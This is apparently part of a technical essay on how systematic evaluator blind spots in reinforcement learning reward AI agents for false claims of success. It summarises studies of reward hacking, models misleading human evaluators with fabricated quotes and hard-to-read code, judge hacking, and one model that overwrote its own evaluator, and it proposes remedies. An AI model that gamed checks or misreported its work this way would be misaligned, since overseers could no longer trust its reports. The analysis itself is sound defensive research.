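Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs. It succeeds in 700, fails and reports the failure in 200, and fails but reports success in 100. Evaluators accept 40 of the 100 false claims and judge everything else correctly, so they are wrong on only 4% of runs.

An honest report of failure earns an average reward of 0, while a false claim earns 0.4. Training therefore favours false claims whenever the agent fails. The table shows what happens if false claims eventually replace every honest report and the agent gets no better at its tasks.

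| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 700 | 700 |
| Honest reports of failure | 200 | 0 |
| False claims of success | 100 | 300 |
| Runs approved | 740 | 820 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 4% | 12% |

To the developer, this looks like an improvement from 74% to 82%. J falls from 0.87 to 0.60 but stays positive, so the formula for random errors would predict only slower learning. The formula treats all failures alike, so it cannot show that one kind earns more reward than another.

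Collecting more labels does not correct systematic errors. With 100 labels on false claims, the 95% confidence interval for their average reward is about 0.30 to 0.50, and with 10,000 labels it is 0.39 to 0.41. The correct value is 0, so the extra labels only make the developer more confident in a wrong estimate.

Taking a majority vote hardly helps. If three evaluators each overlook 40% of false claims, the majority still accepts 35% of them when the evaluators' errors are independent, and 40% when they all overlook the same claims.

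When evaluators share a blind spot, the reward can also rise through false claims. Suppose they accept exactly the false claims that the screenshots cannot disprove. An agent that learns to make only such claims will earn 1 for each, the same as for a real success, and training will no longer favor doing the task.

### Plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that was correct except for one deliberate flaw. The table shows how often each model solved new sums in a single attempt.

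| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |

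The two keywords had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Responses that began with "Certainly" mostly contained sound reasoning, so the models kept their ability but stopped improving once almost every response earned a reward. With "python", the models wrote code they could not run and made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a feature's conditional advantage:

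C(t) = average of A* over all responses that contain feature t

A* is how far a response's true reward is above the average for the same question, in standard deviations. The researchers trained OLMo3-7B with 51 three-word phrases as the rewarded feature. Common phrases with a negative C tended to cause collapse, and phrases with a positive C tended to cause a plateau. Rarer phrases with a negative C usually disappeared. By this logic, an agent that works hard and then overstates its results would stop improving, while one that learns to write the report instead of doing the work could lose its skills.

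The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the harm to training. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but the final results were worse.

A partial reward does not always make bad behavior more common. When the checker accepted wrong "python" responses only half the time, the models did not exploit the flaw, possibly because they could learn to solve the sums and earn the full reward. An agent that has already failed its task can no longer earn the full reward, so even 0.4 is better than the 0 it gets for reporting honestly.

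Systematic false rejections did less harm, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept learning arithmetic. Evaluators who reject valid but unusual methods could similarly push an agent towards conventional ones.

Errors that depend on the task, and not on anything the agent does, also seem less dangerous, because a model cannot choose which problems have weak tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that wrong acceptances by an existing set of programming tests raised the reward during training by about 8 points, but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged and did not become more common over 800 steps. By contrast, in another study the paper describes, an AI judge tended to approve responses with stock opening phrases, which any model can produce,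 and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

### The experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. It used two 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old.

One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, including teachers, writers and students, had three minutes to judge each answer with access to the passage. The other model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. Evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after training.

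These evaluators did not supply the training rewards. For the questions, the researchers used either a reward model trained on earlier human judgements of such arguments or a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbots. They rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
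|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' accuracy before training | 57.1% | 59.2% | 68.7% |
| Accuracy after | 41.5% | 51.8% | 54.3% |
| False acceptance before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False acceptance after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

Approval rose in all three settings, but the models' correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty does not explain the increase.

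Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained, spending slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's code was harder to read, so they had to rely more on those tests, and its wrong programs often passed them. One passed four tests written by an evaluator but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. On the reading questions, the trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing made-up quotes and statistics.

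### What later work disputed and confirmed

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, is the main challenge to that paper. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models received no passage at all. The model could therefore rarely determine the right answer, and the reward could depend only on how plausible an argument sounded.

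Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code had cut short about a third of the prompts, but they would be surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

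In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on a forum, the original researchers replied that a reward model without the passage simulates people who have no time to check a long document. This fairly describes many evaluators of agent runs, who cannot read a whole log. But it does not justify hiding the passage from the model being trained, which left that model little to learn except how to persuade. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained this way, but weak evidence that ordinary training has the same effect when the model can find the truth.

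Two papers from 2026 found the same pattern with AI judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had models answer school mathematics problems, judge their own answers without an answer key, and learn from those judgements. Approval rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. Approval did not inflate when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports the same split between approval and accuracy with separate judges that did not change during training.

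Zhou's result also has a limit that fits the critique. Accuracy was low because the models had to answer without showing their reasoning. When they could reason, they solved 76% to 88% of the problems, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. The gap cannot exceed the error rate, because only wrong answers can receive undeserved approval. Blind spots should therefore matter most on tasks that the agent usually fails.

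Outputs that mislead one judge often mislead others. Zhou also tried accepting an answer only if three judges from different model families all approved it, but the share of wrong answers accepted still rose from 44% to 65% after training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a model learned to restate the user's request with added requirements that its response met. According to Gupta and Joshi, its outputs also misled the stronger judge that the researchers used as their reference.

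Training can improve a model's performance and teach it to exploit errors in the reward at the same time. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that training robots against an AI model's visual success score can raise both the success rate and the number of times the robot handles the wrong object. A rise in true success therefore does not prove that the reward is sound.

### Training on divided opinion

Evaluators can also disagree persistently because they hold different standards, even when nobody has overlooked anything. In the restaurant example, a user asked for a booking through resy.com. Suppose six of ten evaluators accept a booking through another site and four insist on Resy. The table uses made-up votes to compare three actions the agent could take if Resy has no openings.

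| Action | Approve, of 10 | Majority label | Average label | Approval in the less satisfied group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book through another site | 6 (all 6 flexible, no strict) | 1 | 0.6 | 0% |
| Ask the user first | 9 (5 flexible, all 4 strict) | 1 | 0.9 | 83% |
| Book nothing and report back | 3 (no flexible, 3 strict) | 0 | 0.3 | 0% |

With majority labels, booking elsewhere and asking first earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the action that nearly everyone accepts. Average labels preserve the difference in acceptance. A model that predicts each group's verdict separately would also preserve it, and would show which groups object.

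Rosset and colleagues discard this information when they reduce the contractors' outcome labels to a majority verdict. This is convenient for testing an AI judge, but it counts a 2–1 vote the same as a unanimous one.

Keeping the spread of opinion does not settle every conflict. If the user is asleep and the agent can't ask, average labels favour booking elsewhere (0.6 against 0.3), just as majority labels do. An agent trained to maximise the average will book elsewhere every time, not 60% of the time. Scoring each action by its approval in the less satisfied group gives both actions 0. Someone has to choose a standard, or the agent needs a setting that lets each user choose.

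If only one person labels each run, what the agent learns also depends on who labels which runs. Random assignment gives the average label over many runs. But if strict evaluators label restaurant bookings and flexible ones label hotel bookings, the agent may learn a different rule for each. Replacing two of the six flexible evaluators with strict ones would reverse the majority label for booking elsewhere, even though users' wishes had not changed.

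Averaging labels also preserves mistakes. If four of ten evaluators accept a false claim of success, the claim still earns a reward of 0.4. Evaluators should therefore settle the facts first, for example by checking the booking record together. Any remaining disagreement is more likely to be about standards, and only that disagreement is worth keeping in the reward.

### Remedies

Checking the end state has the best support, because it bases the reward on what happened rather than on the agent's description of it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and false acceptance rose much less. Occasional checks may be enough to avoid a plateau. Egashira and colleagues used a correct checker for one training step in ten, and the models that had plateaued then kept improving. When the rewarded keyword was "python", preventing collapse required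 a correct check every second step. In most cases the models still produced the rewarded keyword, but they also did the work correctly.

For the headphones purchase, an end-state check would read the shop's order record. These checks have the usual limits of scripts, and they also fail if the agent can alter them. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that could overwrite its own evaluator. It cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. In a separate test of tool-using agents, securing the checks cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

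When nobody can check the end state, an evaluator could work out the answer before reading the agent's. Zhou's AI judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution with the agent's answer in view, but only about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer first. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou did not test it on people, who would also need more time.

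The evidence for scoring process and outcome separately is weaker. Rosset and colleagues built an AI judge that does this. It wrongly accepted 1% of failed outcomes in the in-house dataset and 8% in the contractors' dataset, compared with 45% and 60% for an older judge. Much of that difference came from a stronger language model, since giving the older judge the same model cut its rates to 10% and 28%. The rest may not come from separate scoring, because the researchers also changed several other parts of the design. They measured the judge's agreement with people but did not train an agent on its scores.

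Separate scores do offer a way to reward honesty. In the example, an honest report of an unavoidable failure would have to earn more than 0.4 in process credit to beat a false claim. The developer could instead subtract a penalty c whenever evaluators catch a false claim. If they accept a share q of false claims, each earns on average

q − (1 − q)c

which is negative when c is greater than q / (1 − q). At q = 0.4, a penalty of 0.67 is enough. If the agent becomes more convincing and q rises to 0.7, as it did for one of Wen and colleagues' models, the penalty must exceed 2.33. A developer who sets it from error rates measured before training could therefore set it too low.

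*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes describing the evaluator and its weaknesses in the training prompt. When the model is deployed, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead, so the model may drop habits it learned to satisfy the flawed one. The developer has to know the weaknesses to describe them.

Auditing runs after training can reveal previously unknown blind spots. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain that earlier checks are not enough because training shifts a model's responses away from those the reward model learned from. The reward model's scores can then keep rising while the behaviour moves away from what people want. Gupta and Joshi describe a weak AI judge that graded medical answers against a rubric. Among the criteria it newly counted as met, the share it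 got wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training.

In the example of 1,000 runs, an audit of 100 approved runs would find about 5 false successes before training and 15 afterwards. But auditors who see only what the first evaluators saw will probably accept the same false claims. They need other evidence, such as the shop's order record or the result of rerunning the agent's code.
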